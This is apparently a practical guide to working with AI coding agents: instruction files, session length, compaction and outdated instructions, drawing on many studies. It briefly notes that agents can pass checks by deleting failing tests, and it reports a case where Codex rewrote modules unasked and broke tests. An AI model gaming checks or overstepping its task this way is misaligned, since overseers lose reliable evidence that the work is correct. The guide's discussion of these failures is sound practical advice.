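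Checks have weaknesses too. An agent can pass a check the wrong way, for example by deleting a failing test, and someone has to state the rule precisely enough for a program to apply it. The command that runs the checks still belongs in the instruction file, along with a rule against weakening them to get a change through.

### Files that the agent writes for itself

In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 72% of respondents generate rules with AI and then refine them, and 35% write rules from scratch (respondents could choose several answers).

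Unedited drafts have done poorly. In the trial by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents succeeded significantly more often with the developers' files than with the generated ones, although neither kind differed reliably from having no file. If the two kinds were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. A model may have helped with the developers' files too, since Gloaguen and colleagues concluded only that people had probably written or edited them. Having a stronger model write the file didn't reliably help either. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 wrote files for the two weaker models, the success rate rose by about 2 points in the popular projects and fell by about 3 in the others.

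This is to be expected, because an agent that drafts an instruction file by reading the project can only write down what the project already contains. A later session could find most of that on its own. Under its own prompt for this job, Claude Code is supposed to leave out parts of the project that are easy to discover, yet every file it generated in the trial contained an overview. The draft can save some searching, but it can't include the reason for a decision somebody made in a meeting, or the mistake that set the team back a week.

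Shepard and Albrecht's files are a partial exception, because a model wrote them but they were improved after failed attempts to fix invented bugs. Feedback may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model writes the files. Someone should still read the result. One refined line for Django, a web framework, directs the agent to a test file under `django/core/tests`. Django keeps its tests in a separate top-level folder, so the model seems to have invented the path. The refining procedure would not have caught this, because none of its steps ran any code.

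None of these trials tested people, so they can't show whether generating the file weakens anyone's ability to supervise an agent. It plausibly could, because people who accept a finished draft miss what they would learn about where the agent goes wrong by adding lines after seeing it make mistakes. But checking whether the agent would go wrong without each line of the draft takes much the same judgement as writing the file by hand. The survey didn't cover how thoroughly people refine their drafts. Rockowitz reports that coding and problem-solving skills have atrophied from lack of use, but blames working with agents in general, not letting them write instruction files.

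## Keeping a session short enough to work well

The brief and the instruction file usually come to a few thousand tokens. An hour into a session, source files, command output and the agent's own replies may take up many times that. Much of that text is no longer needed, and leaving it in the context window can make the agent's work worse.

### How extra text does harm

In July 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 language models on inputs of increasing length. The models performed worse as the inputs grew, even when the text they needed was easy to find, according to McMillan's (2026) summary in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. Those models are now several generations old, as are most of the models in the experiments below, but the experiments still help tell the causes apart.

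Length itself is one cause of worse performance in long sessions. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays. A small Llama model could recite the facts and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question remained. With 30,000 blocked tokens, the same model's score on a test of writing short functions dropped from 57.3% to 7.3%. GPT-4o, a much larger model of the time, lost 3.1 points on that test with 30,000 blank spaces.

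As a remedy, Du and colleagues had a small Mistral model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only those facts. At about 26,000 tokens, its score on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Starting a fresh session from good notes works on the same principle.

Near-matches, such as an old test log, a function with almost the right name, or an earlier copy of a file, are a different problem from length. *CORVUS* (2026) presents a tool that stops a harness from storing duplicate and outdated copies of files, which otherwise pile up in coding sessions. The effect of near-matches is hard to separate from that of length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) came fairly close with a small model, Qwen3-8B, that received 400 records one at a time and had to flag any four-character code it had seen before. The model wrongly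 flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes in the first half of the runs and 39 of 3,740 in the second half. By then the window held many more codes that a new one could resemble, but it was also longer, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

The position of a fact can matter too. "Lost in the Middle", the classic experiment, tested models on questions about a set of documents. They did best when the relevant information was at the start or end and worst when it was in the middle. McMillan looked for the same pattern in instruction files, using 1,650 Claude Code sessions. In most of them, the file included an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. When that instruction was at the top of a 250-line file, 67.7% of functions began with the comment, compared with 61.8% when it was at the bottom, a difference that chance could explain. A 250-line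 file takes up only a small part of the context window, though, so this result is little guide to what happens to a sentence that the programmer typed at turn 20 of 50.

Conflicting instructions did not measurably reduce compliance in the same study. McMillan added a second file with an instruction not to put such comments inside functions, and compliance was 64.1% with the conflict and 63.7% without it. The main instruction was very specific and came with a reason, whereas the second was a general style preference. A conflict between two equally specific instructions might reduce compliance more.

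The last cause is the agent's own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. Each turn named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse when the history contained more errors, even though its length was the same.

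Long histories now cause less trouble on this task. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so length alone barely affected them. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, but the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current coding agents use models that reason this way, but an agent's mistakes also end up in the project's files, where later steps may build on them.

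Extra text seems to do the most harm to information the agent has to carry from one step to the next. Serval's model also kept a running count of the records. It never miscounted in the plain runs, but a block of irrelevant text before each record broke the count in all 20 runs, while hardly affecting the model's arithmetic on the current record. A block of useful text, listing the codes seen so far, also broke the count in every run. When Serval planted a count that was 10 too high, the error persisted in all 20 runs. Repeating the correct count before each record corrected the model's count within two steps. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a short list of the files still to change, repeated as the work goes on.

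Long tasks would fail more often even if extra text did no harm. If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of getting through t steps is p^t. At 99% per step, that chance falls below half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. Splitting the work into two sessions leaves the number of steps the same, so it only improves the odds if the work is checked and corrected in between.

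### Rules that fade during a session

The largest effect McMillan found was a decline in compliance within sessions. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it would include the comment fell by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that complied 80% of the time on the first function would comply about 63% of the time on the sixteenth. Varying the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference.

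The decline varied a lot between tasks. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard, but there was no overall decline when it added a login system. When the agent did leave out the comment, it typically first did so at the fourth function, which is earlier than expected if the rule wears off gradually. Later functions also tended to be of different kinds from earlier ones. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data and asks for someone to replicate it.

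Each session consisted of a single prompt, with a median of 14 agent turns, so most of the windows were probably far from full. A nearly empty window therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep following a rule. Once the agent has written a function without the comment, it may copy its own example, much as in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, though McMillan didn't test this. Clearing the session is a clumsy remedy when the agent follows a rule less reliably after four functions, and a linter that rejects the missing comment would work better.

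### Longer tasks for agents

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website into a spreadsheet. It kept the instructions the same and increased the amount of material, measured as the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see all of it. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly.

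| Material to read | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 96.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 74.7 |
| 32,000 tokens | 84.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 34.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 8.0 |
| 256,000 tokens | 14.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 2.7 |

Length explains only part of these steep drops. A bigger course website has more exams to copy, so the agent has more chances to get one wrong. Opus 4.5 also had a context window of only 200,000 tokens, and when its history outgrew that, the harness cut off the oldest part.

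The individual failures are more informative. One agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no matches and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration correctly as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. Others ignored the required column names. A programmer reviewing the result might not notice these errors, because the output looks complete.

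Zeng and colleagues then tried several ways of managing the context, with 128,000 tokens of material:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Delete old tool output | 40.0 | 24.0 |
| Compaction | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| Tell the model how much room is left | 41.3 | 33.3 |
| Let the model keep notes in files | 44.0 | 30.7 |
| Let the model call tools from a script | 49.3 | 30.7 |

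In the last method, the model writes a short script that fetches the data, filters it and returns only the result, so the bulky output never enters the window. Each score comes from only 75 runs, so chance could explain any one of these differences. But scripts helped all four models that Zeng and colleagues tried them with, including Opus 4.5, while deleting or summarising text afterwards made little difference. Keeping bulky output out of the window seems to work better than removing it later.

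Programmers can do some of this themselves. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* points out that command output stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, and recommends running noisy commands in a subagent or adding quiet flags to them.

### What a long session costs

Splitting a long session in two roughly halves the amount the model reads, because the harness keeps resending the history. If each turn adds 4,000 tokens and the model reads the history once per turn, it reads 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 5.1 million tokens, in a 50-turn session. It reads 1.3 million in a 25-turn session, so two of them take 2.6 million. The saving of 2.5 million comes from the second session, where the model doesn't reread the first session's 100,000 tokens on each of the 25 turns.

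Real totals can be much higher, since an agent may make dozens of tool calls in a turn. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model. By the same formula, that works out to only about 670 new tokens per turn.

Caching lowers the price of this re-reading. The next table uses an illustrative rate of a tenth of the normal price for cached text.

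| | One session of 50 turns | Two sessions of 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 5.1 million | 2.6 million |
| Of which new | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost, in tokens at full price | 690,000 | 440,000 |
| Length of the window at the end | 200,000 | 100,000 |

Without caching, the single session costs about twice as much as the other two together. With caching, it costs about 1.6 times as much, and the difference, measured in full-price tokens, shrinks from 2.5 million to 250,000. Caching weakens the financial argument for short sessions but not the argument about quality, because the context is just as long either way. Changing the model or its effort level partway through a session can break the cache and lose the discount, so Anthropic advises setting both before starting.

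### Continue, clear, compact, delegate or restart

Anthropic published a guide to this choice in April 2026, and a course website, *Claude Code Session Management & 1M Context*, reproduces its table of situations. The questions below cover mostly the same situations, starting with the easiest decisions. In the examples, the agent is working on the export bug.

1. Is the next request a new task? If so, clear. Once the export works, a request to change the login page gains nothing from 60,000 tokens about time zones. Writing release notes for the export fix is also a new task, but the old context helps, so it makes sense to continue.
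2. Has the agent taken a wrong turn? Rewind to the last point where things were going well. Claude Code's `/rewind` command returns the session to an earlier message and drops everything after it. If the agent read five files and then converted the stored times to local time, go back to just after it read the files, and tell it to keep the times in UTC. Check that the bad edits are gone from the files too.
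3. Did it go wrong because the brief was wrong? Restart with a better one. A typical sign is having to correct the agent twice for the same reason. Anthropic's own Claude Code team goes back to planning when work goes off course, as Anthropic describes in its tips for experienced users, and doesn't try to steer the agent mid-task.
4. Will the next step produce a lot of text when only the answer matters? Send it to a subagent. Searching three years of logs for other misplaced orders is a good example. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns 1,000 to 2,000.
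5. Is the task the same, but with the window full of finished debugging? Compact, and say what to keep, such as the failing test and the decision about UTC. The summary may still leave out something important, so it needs checking.
6. If none of these applies, continue.

Rewinding is often better than typing a correction, because a correction leaves the failed attempt in the window and the model has to read both. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests that leaving the failed attempt there matters less for models that reason before answering, but rewinding also saves tokens and takes only a moment.

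Some signs of trouble are visible on the screen. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a benchmark of software agents in long conversations, in which agents increasingly reread files, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries. Claude Code prints a line for each file it reads, so a programmer can spot repeated reads without opening the context window. Another sign is that the agent breaks a rule it followed earlier.

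A restart can also make sense when nothing has gone wrong. A planning discussion leaves rejected ideas and a lot of exploratory reading in the context window. Code with Andrea's *Have you noticed that AI coding agents often perform worse* recommends saving the finished plan to a file, clearing the session and having a new agent work from the file. This also tests whether the plan is complete. If the new agent has to ask why orders belong to the shop's local month, the plan left out something that was only in the conversation.

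Each subagent needs its own complete brief. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of tasks in a simple loop and 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent framework, which offers subagents and automatic compaction. In one kind of task, the model launched many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, so they found nothing. The model then had to do the work itself in a context window that was already filling up, and it eventually made up some details.

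### Clearing too early

Clearing too early also has drawbacks, the simplest being repeated work. besthub.dev's *Mastering Claude Code’s 1M Context*, a retelling of Anthropic's guide, advises never clearing or compacting while the window still holds data the task needs, because the agent will use tokens getting it back. In the arithmetic above, a second session that reloads 10,000 tokens of files reads another 250,000 tokens over its 25 turns, which still leaves most of the saving. Reloading all 100,000 tokens would eliminate the saving.

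Lost information is worse, because the agent may not detect that anything is missing. It can read a file again, but it can't recover what the programmer said about the tax reports in the old session.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured the effect of a harness cutting too much history. Nine models worked through chains of simple operations, such as updating account balances, both with the full history and with a shortened one that carried the current state forward. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one. The models did better with the full history at every chain length.

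Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that length does not. That goes too far, because shortening the history also changed its content, and the loss of useful text could have outweighed any benefit from brevity. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old or small. The result is still a good warning against cutting by a fixed rule, such as keeping only the last ten messages, when later steps depend on earlier ones.

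### Do larger windows make pruning unnecessary?

There is a good case that many programmers don't need to manage session length themselves. The simulated login fix took up about 1% of a million-token window, and at that rate, many programmers will finish a task long before the window is a problem. Models that reason before answering can ignore errors in their history, at least on simple tasks. Harnesses summarise long sessions automatically, and a person who prunes by hand may remove something useful.

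But even Anthropic, which expects people to do less curation as models improve, thinks context windows of every size will suffer from irrelevant material for the foreseeable future, at least where users want the best performance. Part of its explanation is that a model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and that training data contains far more short texts than long ones. It describes the decline in performance as gradual.

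Gemini 3 Flash had a context window of about a million tokens, but it succeeded only 21.3% of the time when it had 128,000 tokens of material to read. It used about 101,000 tokens per task, so most of its window was still free. At least part of the problem was that models stopped searching too soon, which neither a larger window nor manual pruning would obviously fix.

Newer models seem to cope with more text. besthub.dev's *Mastering Claude Code*, another retelling of Anthropic's guide, says decline typically appears at around 300,000 to 400,000 tokens in a window of a million. The user who suggested the phrase "context rot" in 2025 had noticed decline at about 100,000. *Did Claude's 1M Context Window Defeat Context Rot?*, a study guide to a video, reports a 14% loss for Claude Opus 4.6 over 750,000 tokens. These figures are informal or second-hand and come from different kinds of work,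 so they are better evidence that newer models cope with more text than of how much more.

Some programmers become cautious when the context window is about 40% full. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) calls this a rule of thumb with no proven threshold behind it. By this rule, the point for caution is 80,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window and 400,000 in a million-token window, but there is no reason why a model's reliability should scale in proportion to its window size.

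The evidence no longer supports constant pruning within an ordinary task. Clearing between unrelated tasks is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, and long tasks still need some management. An automatic trigger lacks the information to choose a good moment to compact. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, today's agents compact either when the window is nearly full or at fixed intervals, whatever the session contains. The harness can count tokens, but it cannot detect that the programmer is about to change the subject, and it may compact in the middle of a delicate repair. Choosing the moment depends more on understanding the work than on counting tokens, which suggests that a supervisor who understands the task can do it fairly well without much practice.

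A team can measure how long a session can get before its agent becomes unreliable. Jarmak defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. To estimate it, the team could take a few typical bug fixes, start each one after 50,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens of earlier session, and run each several times. If the agent fixes nine out of ten bugs at 200,000 tokens and six out of ten at 400,000, the team has a limit for that model and that kind of work. It should measure again when it changes models.

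## Finding and repairing outdated information

A line in an instruction file can become wrong without anyone editing it, when a team moves some code, replaces a library or reverses a decision. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give examples from large, active projects. The database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, but for 13 days a skill file still described it as a version 18 project. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the repository of OpenAI's Codex included an instruction to update a document that had already been deleted.

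Compilers and tests run on code after every change, so a broken reference soon causes an error. Nothing comparable runs on an instruction file, as Treude and Baltes point out, so a mistake in it can last until a person notices.

Some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. If the company with the export bug moves `export/monthly.py` to another folder, an agent that tries to open the old path gets an error. If the team switches from `print` to a logging library but leaves "report progress with print" in the file, the agent gets no error, because both work. If the company stops producing the tax reports that needed times in UTC, perhaps nothing in the project contradicts the line about keeping them in UTC. Only someone who knows about the decision can tell that the reason for that line is gone.

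### How common outdated lines are

Treude and Baltes ran their checker on the instruction files of 356 public repositories and flagged at least one name as outdated in 23.0% of them. The checker flagged only 230 of 18,048 names (1.27%), typically one per affected repository. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and found that only 32 were definitely outdated. The checker may also have missed some outdated names, because it ignored any that were added after a file's first version. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise rate.

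A larger study, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,346 open-source projects. A program couldn't find the file or folder for 5.3% of the mentions, and after reviewing a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% were real errors. Slightly more than half of those errors had been wrong from the start. Some referred to folders that a team had planned but never created, and others seemed to be invented.

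The same study followed 44,732 paths that were correct at first. Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% of them went stale, typically within three weeks of being written. Developers or their agents had fixed 61% of the stale paths by the end of the study, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. Paths that weren't fixed in that commit tended to stay wrong, and those still stale at the end had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

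Many files get no maintenance. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers in 441 company repositories never changed 73.8% of AI configuration files after first committing them. This count includes settings, skills and agent definitions as well as instruction files, and an unchanged file may still be correct. Findings for open-source projects vary. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had changed 67.0% of Claude Code's instruction files in more than one commit, whereas *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found only one commit for 58.45% of 6,145 configuration files. Those files had a median age of four months, so many had had little time to go out of date.

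Editing a file doesn't necessarily clean it up either, because people mostly add lines. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) describes files that gain content and rarely lose it.

### A test command that ran no tests

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment on outdated lines. One of its cases is pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs. Pyflow's AGENTS.md gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026 the maintainers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`. They edited AGENTS.md twice after that but didn't update the command.

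The researchers planted a small bug in pyflow by reversing a condition, and gave Claude Code a bug report. In the run they describe in detail, this happened:

1. The agent found the bug and fixed it with a search, a read and an edit.
2. To check the fix, it ran the command from AGENTS.md and piped the output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last few lines.
3. The folder no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and exited with an error.
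4. When programs run in a chain like this, the shell by default reports only whether the last one succeeded. `tail` had printed its lines without trouble, so the harness recorded a success.
5. The printed lines did mention that no tests had run. The agent made two more attempts before it had properly tested the fix.

The check took three calls with the original command, two with the line deleted, and one with the command corrected. The agent fixed the bug every time, so someone who looked only at the result would have seen no difference.

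The full experiment used three real outdated lines: the test command, a code location from cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, and instructions from the Rust project aghub for adding a component. All three had remained through later edits to their files, including 13 edits to cog's file. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on 22 bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or deleted, for 732 runs.

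| Outdated line | Used the old path: stale | Corrected | Deleted | Bugs fixed: stale / corrected / deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 79 / 79 / 79 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 84 / 84 / 84 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 79 / 77 / 79 of 80 |

The task largely determined whether the stale line mattered. Every pyflow fix ended with a test run, so agents nearly always reached the bad command. None of the cog bugs required the file that had moved, and no agent looked for it. In aghub, a good brief gave agents some protection. They went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, and still did so in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

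Sonnet did a little more work with the stale test command, using about 7.8 tool calls per run compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. This result is tentative because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers detected no difference in effort for Haiku or for the other two lines.

More worryingly, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet later ran real tests every time, but these were small bugs. On a harder task, an agent might believe the false success, and so might a reviewer who skims the log for a passing test.

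No agent repaired the instruction file or recommended repairing the line. Agents used an old path in 133 runs and mentioned the problem in the final message in only 21 of them. Sonnet usually mentioned the missing test folder if it ran into it while checking a fix, but never if it had run into it earlier, while reproducing the bug. Leaving the file alone was reasonable, since the prompt asked only for a bug fix and many programmers wouldn't want an agent to rewrite its own standing instructions unasked. But the next session then starts with the same bad line.

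The experiment used only three lines and two models from one company, so it can't give a typical cost. It does show that good performance by agents is poor evidence that the instruction file is correct.

### When following the file makes the code worse

Unlike an outdated path, an outdated convention may never cause an error. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which all the existing code used one convention and the instruction file required another, such as `print` instead of logging. They covered 16 kinds of choice and tested each in both directions, so that a model's preference for one convention wouldn't decide the result. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, in 320 runs.

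In the 160 runs under normal conditions, the agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing modules to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

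Xu and Wu's remedy is one sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. It tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, Codex stopped rewriting modules, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. Both agents always reported the conflicts they found.

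Xu and Wu think agents favour the file over the code because of how each reaches the model. The harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a command hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a direct instruction about which source to prefer would probably change the agents' choices whatever the original cause.

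Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, compared a bad written standard with no standard at all. The existing code always showed the better practice, such as storing money as whole cents instead of fractions that can cause rounding errors. They scored 3,385 decisions over ten trials per condition:

| Written standard | Decisions that used the better practice |
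|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Requires the worse practice | 0% |

So deleting a bad convention is better than leaving it in place, and correcting it is better still. The agents in the middle row copied the good examples in front of them only a third of the time, which is lower than one might expect. Telling agents to follow the code, as Xu and Wu did, seems to work better than only removing the rule. This comparison is rough, though, because the two studies used different projects.

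In both experiments, the researchers constructed the conflicts, and every task exposed the agent to one. The percentages show how agents respond to a stale convention but don't measure how often they encounter one in ordinary work.

### When the code is what needs to change

Xu and Wu tested their sentence only where the instruction file was outdated. If the code is wrong instead, the same sentence will make the agent copy the mistake.

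This could happen fairly often with one kind of rule. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also checked 184 dependency rules, which forbid one part of a program from using another part or a particular library. The researchers confirmed that 33 of them, or 18%, were already broken when they were written. For 26 of those 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Only four held at first and appeared to be broken later.

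Several of the broken rules described what the team was working towards. One project had a rule against importing MUI, a library of buttons, menus and other interface parts, because the team was actively removing it. The number of MUI imports in the code fell from 132 when the rule was new to 74 at the last check. An agent told to follow the existing code would find dozens of examples of MUI and might well add another.

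For dependency rules, a mismatch more often meant an unfinished plan than an outdated instruction. We don't know whether that is also true of conventions about things like `print` and logging.

The study suggests writing down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the MUI rule, that might read: "Use our own components in new code. The remaining MUI imports are due for removal, so don't copy them." Nobody has tested whether agents would follow such a line if the user's own file also contained Xu and Wu's sentence.

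A more cautious version of the sentence would ask the agent to report every conflict and wait for a decision. This version is also untested. It would suit supervised sessions, where someone can answer a question in a minute, better than overnight jobs.

### What scripts and models can find

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation written entirely by Claude Code. The project had 54 files of instructions and specifications for agents, about 26,000 lines in total. This documentation failed mainly when specifications went out of date. At least twice, outdated specifications led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a combat specification still described character statistics that had since moved to a new system, so the agent connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked fine, and the error surfaced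 only in testing.

Vasilopoulos's drift detector is a script that runs at the start of each session. It uses a list of which source files belong to which specification. If recent commits changed the source files but not the specification, it adds a warning to the agent's context window. The method takes little computation and works for any kind of text. But it detects only that files changed, so it can warn about a harmless tidying of the code and can't detect a decision made in a meeting. Vasilopoulos didn't measure how many outdated specifications it caught.

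Jarmak uses a similar method for one document, storing a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the source material). If the fingerprint no longer matches, the material has changed since somebody last checked the document. *EA-Graph* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's notes, classifying each one after a change as unaffected, affected or unprovable. A note is unprovable if something it depends on has changed and the agent can't access the new version. The third group is sensible because the agent would otherwise have to guess.

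A language model can also check the documents for contradictions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested this on a personal repository of notes and scripts, using 47 statements known to be out of date. One audit by Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them, and three audits together found 30. Nine audits by three different models all missed the same 12. At least 93% of what each audit reported was correct, so the reports were worth reading, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the documents are up to date. The test probably makes the method look better than it is, because an earlier audit by a language model had helped to find 22 of the 47 statements.

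Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also planted 20 errors. The audits found every wrong schedule and 80% of the dead file paths, but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script does. The audits worked best when another file directly contradicted the error.

Checks that run before every commit were more reliable, but only for the exact problem they covered. Without a check, an agent that added a skill left an outdated skill count somewhere in the documents in all three runs. With the check, the commit failed, the agent corrected the numbers, and no outdated count remained in either of the two completed runs. Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for one form of outdated text, another form turned up within nine days.

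Here is how this might work for some lines in the export company's file:

| Outdated line | What can detect it | What a person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A path to a file that has moved | A script that looks up every path | Usually nothing more than the new location |
| A test command that runs no tests | A script that runs the command and counts the tests | Which tests the line was meant for |
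| "Report progress with print", when all the code uses logging | A model that compares the file with the code | Whether the team finished switching or never agreed to |
| "Do not import MUI", when 74 imports remain | A program that reads the imports | Whether the removal is still going ahead |
| "Keep stored times in UTC for the tax reports", after the reports have closed | Possibly nothing | That the reports have closed, and whether anything else needs UTC |

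A script can do most of the searching in the top rows. In the lower rows, even after a perfect search, deciding which side is right requires knowing what the team intends. None of these studies tested people, so they can't show how well programmers spot outdated lines, or whether programmers get worse at it when a tool does the searching.

### A maintenance procedure

No study has tested a complete procedure. This one combines the measures above with advice from people who maintain such files.

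1. Whoever changes the code corrects the instructions in the same commit. Before renaming or moving anything, search the instruction files for the old name. The history of path claims suggests that a line missed at this point may stay wrong for months.
2. Run a script on every change to check that paths exist and that test commands run at least one test. Treude and Baltes's check needs only standard search commands. For the pyflow problem, a shell setting called `pipefail` makes a chain of programs fail if any program in it fails. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest it but didn't test it, and it doesn't help the agent if it discards the error message.
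3. Give each important rule an owner and a reason. Jarmak also recommends recording what should trigger a review and when to delete the rule. The line about UTC could belong to whoever runs the tax reports, with a note to delete it if nothing else needs UTC once the reports close. That person is far more likely to hear about the closure than someone tidying the file.
4. Review the file when there are signs of trouble. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists several, including correcting the same rule twice, finding two instructions in conflict, and seeing the agent search repeatedly for a command that is already in the file. A regular review catches what nobody noticed. Vasilopoulos spent 30–45 minutes on one every two weeks, and one to two hours a week on all upkeep. A project with a single short file should need much less.
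5. Decide which side is right before editing anything. Look up when the line and the code last changed, and ask the owner if the history doesn't settle it. An agent can draft the edit, but the handbook advises asking for a proposed set of changes with a reason for each one.
6. Correct the line if agents still need the information, and delete it if they don't. Deleting the pyflow command saved Sonnet no work, because it then had to figure out how to run the tests. Missing information can also lead to guesses. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact a task needed, Claude Code with an Opus model reported that it was blocked in all eight runs, while Codex with GPT-5 never did. If nobody knows the right version of a convention, though, deleting it is safer than leaving a wrong one.
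7. Retest old rules after changing models. A rule can be accurate and still be out of date, because it prevents a mistake that newer models don't make. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rules required agents to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. Sonnet 5.5 did so in all six test runs, three of them without the rule. Three runs can't prove that a rule is useless, but the whole set of 30 test sessions, covering five old failures, took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

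After correcting a file, it's also safest to start a new session, because the current one may still have the old text in its context window. Telling the agent about the change may not be enough. *STALE* (2026), a 400-scenario test of general assistants, found that a model can recognise that a memory is outdated and still fail to act on the new information.

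## Checking an automatic summary of a long session

An agent can also lose information in the middle of a session. Once the harness has compacted the session, the agent works from a summary that the programmer often hasn't read. The summary may leave out an instruction or contain a plan that nobody agreed to.

### How compaction works

Harnesses differ in the details, but most follow these steps:

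1. The harness counts tokens as the session grows. It usually acts at 90–95% of the window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the session. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 such requests from widely used agent systems and found that 21 asked for decisions or next steps.
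3. It replaces the history with the summary, and many harnesses keep the last few turns word for word. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, report that Claude Code also gives the model a note explaining that the summary doesn't cover those turns and may be out of date, and where to find the full transcript.
4. It reloads some files from disk. A developer writing as rulestack, in *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, tested eight compactions. The project's main CLAUDE.md came back every time, but the text of a skill used earlier was missing after two of them.
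5. When the window fills again, a new summary replaces the old one and everything that has happened since.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, state the rule in symbols. With z′ for the context before any shortening, it is:

- z′ = zₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)
- zₜ₊₁ = z′ if |z′| ≤ B
- zₜ₊₁ = C(z′; B) if |z′| > B

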